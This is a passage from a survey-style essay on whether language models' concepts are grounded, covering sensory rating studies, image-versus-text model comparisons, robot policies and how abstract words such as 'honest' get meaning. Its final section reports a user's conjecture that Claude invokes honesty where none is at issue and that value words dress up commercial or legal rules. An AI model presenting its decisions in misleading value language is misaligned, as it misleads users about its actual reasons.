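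### Why movement came out worst

Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results may be weak because people write less about movement than about sights and sounds, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

The instructions may also have contributed, because people who gave the Lancaster motor ratings saw pictures of the five body parts, while the models read descriptions of them. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), another comparison of models with these norms, left out the motor ratings for this reason.

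The wording of the question mattered too. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.88 on a separate set of ratings about grasping, compared with 0.66 on ratings of how strongly people feel they experience a word through actions with the hand or arm. People's own ratings on the two questions correlate at only 0.55, so the questions measure different things.

### Did learning from images help?

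GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 learned from text only. If images made the difference, GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and Gemini's over PaLM 2 should have been largest on dimensions related to sight. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each dimension was related to sight by correlating people's ratings on that dimension with their ratings for sight. The correlation was strong for imageability (0.69) and almost absent for taste (0.01). These correlations accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% of the variation in Gemini's.

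But the models in each pair also differed in size, training text and later training, and the companies have published few details. GPT-4 improved on taste too. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual raters on taste fell 2.79 standard deviations short of the agreement between raters, while GPT-4's fell 0.05 short. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Comparing matched models can test the effect of images more directly.

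### Newer models have narrowed the sensory gap

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions, using statements of the form "I relate this word to …". Five of the dimensions are sensory: colour, visual form, touch, sound, and taste or smell. Only one, self-motion, concerns movement. These are some of the correlations with people's ratings:

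| Model | Sensory | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | 0.53 |

The stronger models have largely closed the sensory gap on this test. Qwen3 8B and both Llama models are text-only, so a model can predict people's sensory ratings well without images. Qwen3-VL 8B, a related model that also learned from images, scored only 0.30. Size seems to matter more than learning from images, at least within the Llama and Gemma families.

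The models still do poorly on movement, and larger ones do no better. However, this is weak evidence because it comes from a single item, self-motion, which the psychologists who designed the ratings grouped with emotion and thought rather than with the senses. Repeating the five Lancaster motor ratings with these models would be a better test.

A model that predicts ratings well may still describe things differently from people when it isn't told which dimension to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues also asked models for five properties of each of 119 concrete words. They sorted the properties into four types, such as features of the thing itself and situations in which people encounter it, and compared how often each type appeared for each word. The models' correlations with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, while people's correlation with one another was above 0.9.

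A model may still have the information when its ratings match people's poorly. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026), Wu, Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on people's Lancaster ratings for 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. Before training, its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though it can process images. After training, its correlations exceeded 0.8 on 7 of the 11 dimensions. The correlation for touch rose from 0.32 to 0.83, but for taste it rose only from 0.36 to 0.56.

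This training gave the model words and numbers but no sensory input. It included no ratings for the test words, so the model's knowledge of those words came from earlier training. The new training seems mostly to have taught it to turn that knowledge into ratings. Training on Dutch sensory ratings also improved the model's English ratings, including those for movement, which the Dutch ratings didn't cover.

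Training on multiple-choice questions about perception helped much less than training on ratings. The correlation for touch reached only 0.53, and five dimensions didn't improve. This suggests poor consistency across question formats, although the team used only 800 multiple-choice questions, compared with 25,938 rating examples.

### Agreement with people or with things?

A high correlation between a model's ratings and people's ratings shows that the model matches human judgement, but not that its concepts are accurate. For valence, this is nearly the same thing, because a word is pleasant if people find it pleasant. For the senses, people's ratings can be wrong. Most tulips have little scent, but people might rate "tulip" highly for smell because they associate flowers with scent, and a model that matched their ratings would make the same mistake.

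People's sensory ratings of words may come partly from language. Few people have touched a wolf, so someone rating how strongly people experience wolves through touch has to rely on dogs, stories and pictures. If raters learned some of their answers from what others say, a text-only model could learn the same answers that way too. Agreement between models and people on such words is therefore weak evidence about whether sensorimotor grounding is necessary.

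Comparing a model with measurements avoids part of this problem. Gurnee and Tegmark did this when they compared Llama 2's hidden states with the real coordinates of places. Researchers could do the same for weight, hardness or melting point. A model might have read these values in reference tables, but its concept would still match the things measured.

### What people born blind know

People blind since birth show how much someone can learn about appearance without seeing. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* reviews studies since the 1980s, which have found that these people's judgements of colour similarity often correlate well with sighted people's, though they vary more from person to person.

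In a 2021 study, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people what colour various objects commonly are, and how likely two objects of the same kind are to be the same colour. Sighted people agreed with one another more than blind people did on the first question, but the groups did equally well on the second. Both expected two bananas or two fire engines to match in colour more often than two pairs of trousers, and they gave similar reasons, such as how plants grow or what people need an object for.

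Blind participants who gave a different colour from sighted ones often had a coherent explanation. Some said that polar bears are black to absorb heat, which is the right colour for their skin, though not their fur. According to Trott, the same researchers found broadly similar results for other aspects of animals' appearance, such as whether they are scaly or furry, and for verbs such as "glimmer". In many cases, the two groups' answers were indistinguishable.

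Colour is the clearest example because only sight detects it directly. People who have never seen colour must have learned what they know about it from what others said and from their own reasoning. Their knowledge is therefore evidence against the view that someone has to see colours to know anything about them.

Studies of blind people don't settle what a system with no senses could learn. A blind person has held and eaten strawberries, so when she hears that strawberries are red, she adds a fact to a concept that already has sensorimotor grounding. This fits Harnad's account of how people learn "zebra" from a description. The right human comparison for a text-only model would be someone like Izzy in his sensory deprivation chamber.

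Kim and Bedny also argue that people don't just absorb patterns in language, but use what they hear to build causal theories, for example about why animals have the colours they do, and draw conclusions from them. They contrasted people with text-analysis programs in the time of GPT-3 or earlier, and current models may reason more like people. But people learn from far less language. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read.

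Early experiments on language models also used colour. Abdou and colleagues reported in 2021 that models of the time had recovered some of the structure of perceived colour from text alone, meaning relations such as orange being closer to red than to blue. This was striking at the time but is less surprising now that text-only models predict a range of sensory ratings.

### Comparing text models with image models

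Researchers can also compare text models with models that learned from pictures, without relying on human ratings. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It treats text and images as different shadows of the same world, and is named after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of things.

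Their argument starts from how often two events *a* and *b* occur together compared with chance, which is their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one description and one picture, PMI values are the same in text as in images. Certain training methods make the dot product of two vectors approximate the PMI of the things they represent. With enough data, a text model and an image model trained this way would end up with the same arrangement of vectors, apart from a rotation.

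To test for convergence, researchers give a language model a set of captions and an image model the matching pictures. For each item *i*, they find its *k* nearest neighbours among the captions, *N*text(*i*), and among the pictures, *N*image(*i*). The item's score is the share of neighbours in common,

*s*(*i*) = |*N*text(*i*) ∩ *N*image(*i*)| / *k*,

and the overall score is the average over all items. A score of 1 means that the two models always choose the same neighbours. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia with *k* = 10, and found that stronger language models scored higher.

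*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a small set can reveal only coarse similarity. If a set contains only a few cars, they will be each other's nearest neighbours in both models because nothing else is close. With more cars, a car's nearest neighbour might be one photographed from the same angle in the image model, and one of the same make in the language model. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 on the original set to 0.008 when neighbours could come from 15 million pairs. Two image models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the larger number of candidates alone doesn't explain the fall.

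When Koepke and colleagues increased *k* to 1% of the set, the agreement between text and images stayed stable. The models therefore agree about broad kinds of things, such as cars and birds. More detailed captions improved agreement on another set of pictures, but the benefit levelled off once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues think text and image models both represent fine detail consistently but arrange it differently.

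Their results on the other set, which has labelled categories, make the distinction between coarse and fine less clear. They measured agreement between text and image models as a percentage of the agreement between two image models. This was 77% to 85% for the order of similarities within a category and about 84% for the similarities between category averages, but only 51% to 58% for the order of similarities across all the pictures.

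Researchers disagree about which similarities are genuine. Larger networks can score higher by chance, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared similarity scores with those for randomly paired inputs. After this correction, most evidence that the overall arrangements grow more similar disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods were about 1% of the set, so they also reflect coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that the trend in overall similarity kept its direction after the correction when the data were prepared in the original way, and concludes that global convergence "remains open".

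Coarse agreement between a text model and an image model is useful evidence that the text model's concepts fit the world, because photographs record how things look regardless of what anyone says about them. But people choose what to photograph, so both models may reflect what people find worth noticing. The comparison also covers only appearance, not smell, weight or movement.

### Is a shared structure a kind of grounding?

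In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) think the structure shared by text and images could help solve the symbol grounding problem. People experience mountains and trails together, so they write "mountain" and "trail" together and photograph them together. The patterns in text and images match because people's experience of the world caused both. On their account, a model's words have meaning because its patterns have the right causes.

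Ramidi and Scharp apply this to Bender and Koller's octopus. If the octopus got a camera and built a map of similarities among its pictures, it could look for the transformation that best fits this map onto its map of the islanders' words. With that transformation, it could make a picture of a coconut without having seen one. They cite an experiment that matched images with words in this way, without any paired examples, and got 51% right in a task with ten categories, where guessing would get 10%.

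This is a good reply to the claim that text contains nothing that could connect words with things. But the octopus makes the connection only after it gets a camera, and a text-only model has just the map of words. Koepke and colleagues also found that text and images agree at the level of broad categories like these ten, so a method that can tell cars from birds might not be able to tell one kind of finch from another.

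Ramidi and Scharp reject the stronger claim that shared structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality. In one of their examples, the word "dragon" has similar neighbours in English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. The two languages and the pictures agree even though dragons don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp also accept that the agreement might come partly from the methods that produce the vectors, or from the ways people experience the world.

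The dragon example is also a problem for treating shared structure as referential grounding. If "dragon" and "coconut" both have a stable place in every map, the maps don't show which word refers to something real. Ramidi and Scharp's account distinguishes the two by causal history, since coconuts helped cause what people wrote about coconuts. Cojocariu would reply that causal history isn't enough.

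## Does training on images or action make concepts more reliable?

Text models and image models sort things into similar broad categories, so text already contains some of the information in images. If training on images adds more, a model trained on both should have better concepts even when it is given only text. Researchers test this by giving the same written questions, without images, to an image-trained model and a text-only model.

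### Joining an image encoder to a language model

Developers usually start with a finished language model and connect it to an image encoder, a network that cuts a picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. In Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, a small network converts the patch vectors into the kind of vector the language model uses for tokens, and the model processes them in one sequence with the text. In Llama 3.2 Vision, extra attention layers add information from the patch vectors to the vector for each text token. The developers then train the combined model on pictures paired with text, often questions and answers about the pictures.

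GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in much more than image training, so a better test compares the same language model before and after image training. Even then, a difference could come from the added text, because the training includes captions and questions as well as pictures.

Few developers publish both models in such a pair. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) found three suitable families: Qwen, Mistral with its image-trained version Pixtral, and LLaVA. They left LLaVA out of their main analysis because it got their task right for only 6% of pictures.

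### Do image-trained models answer written questions better?

*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) reports a clear benefit from training on images. The researchers gave about 12,000 written questions to two pairs of models: Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.2 11B Vision, and Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.2 90B Vision. The vision models' extra parameters are in the image encoder and the layers that connect it to the language model.

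They also scored how concrete each question was by averaging over its *n* words,

*C*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *c*(*w*ᵢ),

where *c*(*w*) is mostly people's average rating of the word from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). Image training went with a rise in accuracy from 68.0% to 77.5% in the smaller pair and from 78.8% to 85.5% in the larger one. In both pairs, the gap was widest for the most concrete questions, which is what one would expect if pictures had improved the models' concepts of visible things.

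The separate results make this explanation less convincing:

| Questions about | 8B, text only | 11B Vision | 70B, text only | 90B Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| school science, easier | 86.5% | 89.2% | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| school science, harder | 65.7% | 78.4% | 89.1% | 91.6% |
| a passage, answered yes or no | 76.2% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| what a pronoun refers to | 52.4% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 78.9% |
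| general common sense | 61.5% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| everyday physical tasks | 35.3% | 71.9% | 54.0% | 74.5% |
| social situations | 64.4% | 71.2% | 65.1% | 78.7% |

The questions about physical tasks have two options, so guessing would score 50%. The smaller text-only model scored 35.3%, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form. Leaving these questions out narrows the overall gap from 9.5 to 7.1 points in the smaller pair and from 6.7 to 5.4 in the larger one. Because the questions concern ordinary objects, many of them probably count as concrete, and a formatting problem there would look like a benefit of training on images. In the larger pair, the second-largest gain was on social situations, where images should matter less than for physical tasks.

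A more basic problem is that the paired models may differ in more than their training on images. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, it said that it had trained the connecting layers without changing the language model's parameters, so that the models would keep their abilities with text. If that holds for the versions tested, both models in a pair should answer a prompt with no picture in nearly the same way. But the paired models differed in their answers and in their patterns of attention, possibly because of later training on instructions or the way the software handled the prompts. Until someone explains the difference, the gap is weak evidence about the effect of training on images.

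Singh and colleagues found no benefit from training on images in a task that should reveal one. The model is given computer code that draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the coordinates of each line's ends, and has to count each kind of shape. The lines come in random order, so the model must work out which ones belong together. Both shapes have four sides, so it must then estimate the angles to tell them apart. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did far better when they could see the finished drawing.

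Given only the code, the image-trained models did about as poorly as their text-only counterparts. This was true whether they answered immediately, saw three examples first, or saw examples and could also reason in writing. Singh and colleagues conclude that image training taught these models to use a picture that is present, but not to visualise what they read.

Perhaps text alone had already taught the models everything about shapes that they could apply to code. To check, the team made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL 7B. One copy, the teacher, saw a drawing, and the other, the student, read the code for it. Training then moved the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at the point where each was about to reply, by lowering the average over examples and layers of

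‖ *h*student/‖*h*student‖ − *h*teacher/‖*h*teacher‖ ‖².

Neither copy was given the counts or told to count. Afterwards, the student usually counted shapes from code better than either original model. The improvement extended to drawings of up to eight shapes, although training had included no more than four. It was modest when the prompt contained examples. The student had therefore learned something that ordinary image training had not taught it. This evidence comes from one artificial task and a single 7-billion-parameter student model.

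### Do they judge words more as people do?

Roy and colleagues also asked their larger pair of models to rate how concrete words are. The vision model's ratings were slightly closer to people's, with an average divergence of 9.4 versus 10.1, and they were closer for more concrete words. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used human ratings from the same collection and found the opposite with Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

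They tested about 2,100 words for concreteness and a similar number for imagery, which is how easily a word calls up a mental picture. They averaged each model's ratings over five wordings of the question and computed the root mean square error,

RMSE = √[ (1/*n*) Σ (model's rating − people's rating)² ],

so lower is better. The last column shows what happened when the prompt also included a photograph chosen to match the word:

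| Words rated | Qwen2.5, no picture | Qwen2.5-VL, no picture | Qwen2.5-VL, matching photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness (1 to 5), all | 0.745 | 0.984 | 0.943 |
| abstract words | 0.715 | 0.765 | 1.069 |
| concrete words | 0.769 | 1.136 | 0.821 |
| Imagery (1 to 7), all | 1.275 | 1.394 | 1.782 |
| low-imagery words | 1.389 | 1.641 | 2.339 |
| high-imagery words | 1.158 | 1.113 | 1.006 |

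When given no picture, the image-trained model matched people less closely on both scales. On concreteness, its disadvantage was largest for concrete words, where training on images should have helped most, though it did slightly better on words that are easy to picture.

A photograph brought Qwen2.5-VL's ratings of concrete words closer to people's but pushed its ratings of abstract words too high. People rate "nature" 2.92 for concreteness. Qwen2.5-VL rated it 3 with a blank picture and 5 with a photograph. The question was about the word, so the photograph should have made little difference. Jiang and colleagues asked 50 people to rate 500 words for imagery in the same way. The participants' ratings also rose when they saw photographs, but did not become less accurate across the board as the models' did.

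The two teams measured agreement differently. One used RMSE, which depends on how a model uses the scale. A model that puts every word in the right order but rates each one half a point too high has an RMSE of 0.5. Image training may therefore have changed how Qwen uses the numbers more than it changed Qwen's concepts. Roy and colleagues compared the spread of a model's ratings for a word across many questions with the spread of people's ratings. Their printed prompt gives a scale from 1 to 7, but people had used a scale from 1 to 5, so the size of the divergence is hard to interpret.

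They also report that words of similar concreteness lie closer together in the vision models, and they link this to the better answers on concrete questions. But in the smaller pair of models, the average distance fell both for the most concrete words (from 0.76 to 0.66) and for the most abstract ones (from 0.87 to 0.75), so the change was not limited to things one can see. The distances also come from a two-dimensional map of the vectors, which can distort how far apart groups are.

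### Does the model use what it learned from pictures?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, took a different approach. They removed something visual from the hidden states of image-trained models and observed which written tasks suffered. They first computed the average vector for text, *μ*text, and for pictures, *μ*image, and took the direction between them:

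*v* = (*μ*text − *μ*image) / ‖*μ*text − *μ*image‖.

While the model read a prompt with no picture, they subtracted from each hidden state *h* the part that lay along this direction,

*h* ← *h* − *α*(*h* · *v*)*v*,

where *α* = 1 removes all of that part.

In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles pictures and text as tokens in one vocabulary, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a task about following written directions and raised it by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect, and neither did directions that made up as large a share of the hidden states. Nine of the ten models tested showed a similar contrast between spatial and symbolic tasks, and the tenth did too after the team recomputed the direction from real pictures.

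The contrast has exceptions. In BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates pictures, the same procedure lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 53.6 points. Performance on long tasks that involve tracking changes but have no spatial content also depended partly on the direction, so the direction is not purely spatial.

The results show that the models use this direction when they reason about space in text, but not that training on images improved their reasoning. A model could rely on this direction after training on images and still reason no better than it did before.

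Zhang and colleagues also tested whether image training had created the direction. Removing Chameleon's direction from the text-only LLaMA-7B lowered its score on following directions by only 2.0 points, and they conclude that image training made Chameleon depend on it. However, the two models differ in more than image training. Meta trained Chameleon from scratch on text and pictures together, so a direction that matters in Chameleon need not correspond to anything in LLaMA-7B.

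The Qwen models allow a better comparison. When the team removed Qwen2.5-VL's direction from Qwen2.5-7B, the text-only model's accuracy fell by 18.5 points more on the spatial task than on the symbolic one, so it already relied on that direction without any training on images. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the difference was 30 points, compared with about 34 for its base model before image training. The base model also lost about 5 points on every task, so image training seems to have made the effect more selective without making it larger. Qwen3's developers have not fully disclosed the base model's training data, which leaves some doubt about this second comparison.

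The team's results for BAGEL suggest why a model might learn about space from pictures and still not use it for text. BAGEL interprets and generates pictures by separate routes. A simple classifier could read information from the direction for interpreting pictures with 73% accuracy, but removing that direction did no particular harm to spatial reasoning. Removing the direction for generating pictures lowered spatial accuracy by 16.8 points more than symbolic accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning to generate pictures stores spatial information in a form that later layers can easily use. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL does not generate pictures and still showed the effect. Training otherwise identical models with and without picture generation would test the idea.

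### Why the image studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues measured whether models depend on a visual direction, while Singh and colleagues measured whether image training improves answers. A model can depend on a visual direction even if image training doesn't improve its answers, so the results for Qwen2.5 are compatible. Singh and colleagues could also read about as much information on the shapes from the text-only model's hidden states as from the image-trained model's. That fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the text-only model already had much of what the image-trained one used.

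The tasks also differ in how much a model can learn about them from text. Following directions requires a model to update one position, and people write directions often enough for a model to learn this from text. Recovering shapes from shuffled coordinates requires lengths and angles that few texts spell out. Rating a word for concreteness may not require images, since the previous section showed that text-only models can predict many of people's ratings.

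Of these four studies, only the one by Roy and colleagues reports that image training raised scores on written questions, and the paired models it compares may differ in more than image training. The other three better support the narrower claim that image training can change how a model processes spatial text without making it more accurate. These findings could be connected by testing the student model that learned to count shapes from code. If removing a visual direction from that model also removed its improvement, that would indicate that the gain came from visual information the model uses.

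### Pointing first, then reading

In his *Confessions*, Augustine described learning words as a child by watching his elders name things and point at them. Wittgenstein objected that learning can't start with pointing, because a child who sees someone point at a banana must already know whether the word means the fruit, its colour or its shape. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) turns this dispute into an experiment by training a model first on the equivalent of pointing, then only on how words are used.

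The model is small and learns by filling in blanks in about 10 million words of text. Each word's vector normally starts as random numbers. Bylinina instead used an image encoder to compute a vector for each of 563,000 labelled picture regions. Each word started with the average vector of the regions it labelled, so "banana" started with the average for many bananas. The encoders had learned from images without captions, so the starting vectors brought in no extra language. After this starting point, the model learned from text alone, as the comparison model did.

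In all nine versions of the experiment, the visual start improved scores on a test of what objects are like, by an average of 1.30 points. It made no consistent difference to grammar. Bylinina then built a test of visual properties, in which the model should assign a higher probability to "A cucumber is green" than to "A dune is green". The visual start raised accuracy by 2.2 to 2.9 points in three repeated runs, and the gain was largest for colour.

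It is unclear whether the improvement came mainly from the words with pictures. Words that label pictures also tend to be common, and once Bylinina accounted for frequency, pairs of nouns with picture vectors gained 1.2 points while other pairs gained 1.0. She also generated pictures for 1,155 more words and retrained the model, but it didn't improve further. This was a poor test because the new vectors were so similar to one another, with an average cosine of 0.71, compared with 0.002 for vectors from real photographs.

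Training on text changed the word vectors so much that the cosine between a word's final vector and its starting vector was only about 0.15. But the words kept some of their original arrangement relative to one another. The similarities among their vectors still had a correlation of 0.31 with the similarities among their pictures, compared with 0.10 in the model that started from random vectors.

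The result supports part of each view. A single visual introduction can help a model learn what things are like, but the model still has to learn how people use the words. The benefit was small even when the model was trained on very little text, and current models are trained on over a million times more. The experiment doesn't show whether a visual introduction would still help them.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

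Harnad wanted a learner to act as well as see. Robots seem to be a good case to study, since a robot has to use a word such as "cup" to guide its arm to a cup.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether robot policies, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, follow their instructions. In a scene where several tasks were possible and only the instruction identified the right one, a policy completed the instructed task in 97% of trials. In scenes whose layout had always been paired with one task, it never carried out an instruction to do a different one. A policy trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% and 0%, so whether the same network followed instructions depended on the scene.

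The reason lies in the training data. If the layout always identifies the task, then

*P*(movement | layout, words) = *P*(movement | layout),

and a policy that ignores the words fits the data as well as one that reads them. The same thing can happen to a visual cue. When the team added a visual tag to every training image to show which task was due, the policy never learned to use it, because the instruction already supplied the same information. Giving a model another source of information doesn't ensure that it learns from it.

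A second policy, π0.5, followed the changed instruction in 28% of the same trials and completed neither task in 42%. In the remaining 30% or so, it presumably did what the layout suggested. How often a policy ignores its instructions therefore depends on how developers train it.

People combine their senses differently. If a visual cue has error variance *σ*²V and a verbal one has *σ*²L, the best weight for the visual cue is

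*w*V = (1/*σ*²V) / (1/*σ*²V + 1/*σ*²L),

and experiments on perception find that people come close to this. A cue keeps its weight even when another cue usually agrees with it, so it is available when the two conflict. Xie and Alanwar also gave six vision-language models pictures and text that disagreed. As one source became less reliable, the models shifted towards the other, but by only 11% to 82% of the ideal amount, and many answers simply copied the text.

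Ordinary success rates would not show the robots' problem. If a policy has only ever fetched cups in a particular room, it will bring a cup when asked for one there, whether or not it has a usable concept of a cup. Testing for the concept requires an instruction that conflicts with what the policy has learned to do in that layout.

These experiments show whether words guide action, but not whether acting changed what the words stand for inside the model. Policies such as π0.5 also learn mainly by copying recorded demonstrations, whereas Harnad had in mind a learner who discovers her own mistakes. To test his idea, researchers could ask a model written questions about "heavy" or "fragile" before and after it practises lifting and stacking objects. Comparing it with a second copy that had only read descriptions of the same attempts would separate the effect of acting from that of extra information.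 Neither Xie and Alanwar nor the image studies report such a comparison.

### Consistency, fit, correction and drift

Bylinina provides the clearest evidence of better fit, because her two models differed only in their starting vectors and she tested them on the properties of objects. Singh and colleagues found no improvement in fit, since their matched models miscounted the shapes about as often after image training as before.

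The evidence is less favourable on consistency. The gain Bylinina reported depended on wording. It was 2.3 to 3.1 points when the property appeared in longer sentences or in phrases such as "the green cucumber", but there was no gain in plain sentences such as "A cucumber is green". Jiang and colleagues' results with photographs also suggest inconsistency, because an image-trained model can change its judgement of a word when an unrelated part of the prompt changes. Text-only models do not have this particular weakness.

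Jiang and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by telling Qwen2.5-VL that the picture might be irrelevant and that it should rate the word alone. This reduced its errors on words that are hard to picture, but often made its ratings of concrete words worse. The robot policies that kept doing the usual task when the instruction changed failed more completely than Qwen2.5-VL did.

Both of these are corrections within a single prompt. None of the six studies measured whether training on images or action helps a model when a community changes its use of a word, or whether it keeps the model's own use stable during further training. The closest test of that stability is still the 2019 translation experiment, in which including pictures in the reward helped stop "punk" from replacing "child".

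Researchers could also easily use minimal pairs to study redefined words. They could give Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL the same glossary, in which "apple" means "river", and measure how strongly the old meaning interferes in each. Image training might help keep the two concepts distinct, but it might also tie "apple" more strongly to the fruit and make the new meaning harder to adopt.

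## What could ground abstract and moral words such as "honest"?

A parent can teach a child "cup" by pointing at cups, but nobody can point at honesty. Suppose two shopkeepers look and sound the same when they tell a customer "We're closed", but one believes it and the other is lying to get rid of the customer. The liar may be right by accident, if a colleague has already locked the door. Honesty therefore differs from truth, because it depends on how people's words relate to their beliefs.

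If a word needs a link to the senses, it isn't obvious how "honest" gets one, for people or for language models.

### How far definitions can reach

One answer is indirect grounding, which connects a word to the world by defining it with words that are already connected. For example, "zebra" can be grounded through "horse" and "stripes". Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, give "Schadenfreude" as an abstract example. An English speaker can learn it from the definition "glee at another's misfortune" if she knows those words.

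Harnad's figure of about 1,000 starting words comes from research on how words can be learned from definitions. A learner can add any word whose definition uses only words she already knows, then use the new word to learn others. She gets stuck only when the remaining words define one another in a circle, so her starting set has to include at least one word from every circle.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest starting set found |
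|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

The kernel is what remains after repeatedly removing words that no remaining definition uses. The starting sets are only 1.3% to 1.5% of the words analysed. For the two larger dictionaries, these sets are close to the smallest possible but may not be the smallest.

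These words don't all name things one can point at. Most of the kernel is a densely connected core, whose words are less concrete on average than the rest of the kernel. Every smallest set includes some core words, and these were even less concrete than a random sample of the core. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a learner with the smallest possible vocabulary would need to acquire some fairly abstract words without definitions.

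Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also simplified the definitions by using only the first meaning of each word and ignoring grammar and small words such as "if". Ignoring grammar matters for "honest" because "she says what she believes" and "she believes what she says" contain the same main words, but only the first describes honesty.

### Following "honest" down

Ordinary definitions lead from "honest" to simpler words in a few steps:

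1. Honest: telling people what you believe, without trying to deceive them.
2. Deceive: to make someone believe something false.
3. False: not true.
4. Believe: to think that something is true.
5. True: agreeing with the facts.
6. Fact: something that is true.

A child can learn "tell", "someone" and "make" by watching people and doing things. The last two definitions are circular, so she has to learn "true" or "fact" in some other way. She could learn "true" from examples, such as when her brother says there is a biscuit in the tin and she opens it to check. She uses her senses to check, but true statements are alike in matching how things are, not in appearance.

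The chain stops being perceptual at "believe", because nobody can see another person's belief. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues face a similar problem with "glee", and suggest teaching it by pointing to people who look and act gleeful and have a reason to be. A child might learn "believe" the same way, by watching her brother search a tin that she has secretly emptied. Learning "honest" this way is harder, since a good liar tries to behave just as an honest person would.

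### Feelings, other people and conduct

Psychologists have proposed other ways for people to ground abstract words, including through emotion and interoception, the perception of sensations inside the body. *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge* describes a study in which people rated abstract words as more strongly linked to these sensations than concrete words were. Part of the difference came from emotion words, which tend to be abstract. *Emotional and Social Dimension of Abstract Concepts Meet with Interoception* reports that the right anterior insula, a brain region crucial for interoception, causally supports the emotional and social sides of abstract words.

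Guilt after lying, or shock at discovering a lie, could help a person learn what "honest" means. But someone who lies calmly is still lying, so the feeling can't determine which acts the word covers.

A second account gives more weight to the role of other people in learning. Fini and Borghi (2019), in *Sociality to Reach Objects and to Catch Meaning*, argue that children can learn concrete concepts more independently, because the things they refer to have clear boundaries, but need others to master abstract ones. *Effects of social experience on abstract concepts in semantic priming* supports this view by citing studies in which people who were listing a concept's features tended to mention acts of communication if the concept was abstract. Borghi, Mazzuca and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Words as Social Tools*, also draw on research with clinical groups and point out where more evidence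 is needed.

The third account is that patterns of behaviour across situations ground these words. *What's on the Inside Counts* describes theories that tie an abstract concept to the sights and actions its word calls up in different contexts. For "honest", these might include returning extra change, admitting a mistake and giving an unwelcome answer.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) provides some evidence that people's moral judgements depend on conduct rather than wording. The researchers changed a few words or letters in 30 descriptions so that the conduct changed. People gave an average morality rating of 2.56 to someone who pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When the ending became "before buying food for their children", the rating fell to −0.32. GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from 3.70 to 3.81, though newer models may do better.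 Because people were reading descriptions, the result doesn't show that they needed to see or act to make these judgements.

These accounts are compatible, and many researchers combine them. Text can supply much of the grounding that the second and third describe, because people write about honest and dishonest conduct and argue over what to call it. Text can describe guilt but can't produce the feeling. Harnad would add that definitions can't help a text-only model either.

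### Can misuse of "honest" change the concept?

A model that learns "honest" from how people use the word may also learn from people who misuse it. In August 2026 a user of Anthropic's Claude models conjectured that this is already happening. The user noticed that Claude often says it has to be honest when nothing dishonest is in question, such as before saying it is unsure whether it has feelings. The user also thinks developers use "honest" to mean "not flattering" and call rules that exist for legal or commercial reasons "care".

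On this view, the misuse first blurs each word's meaning. With enough examples, the model then learns to present any decision in the language of values, whatever the reason for it.

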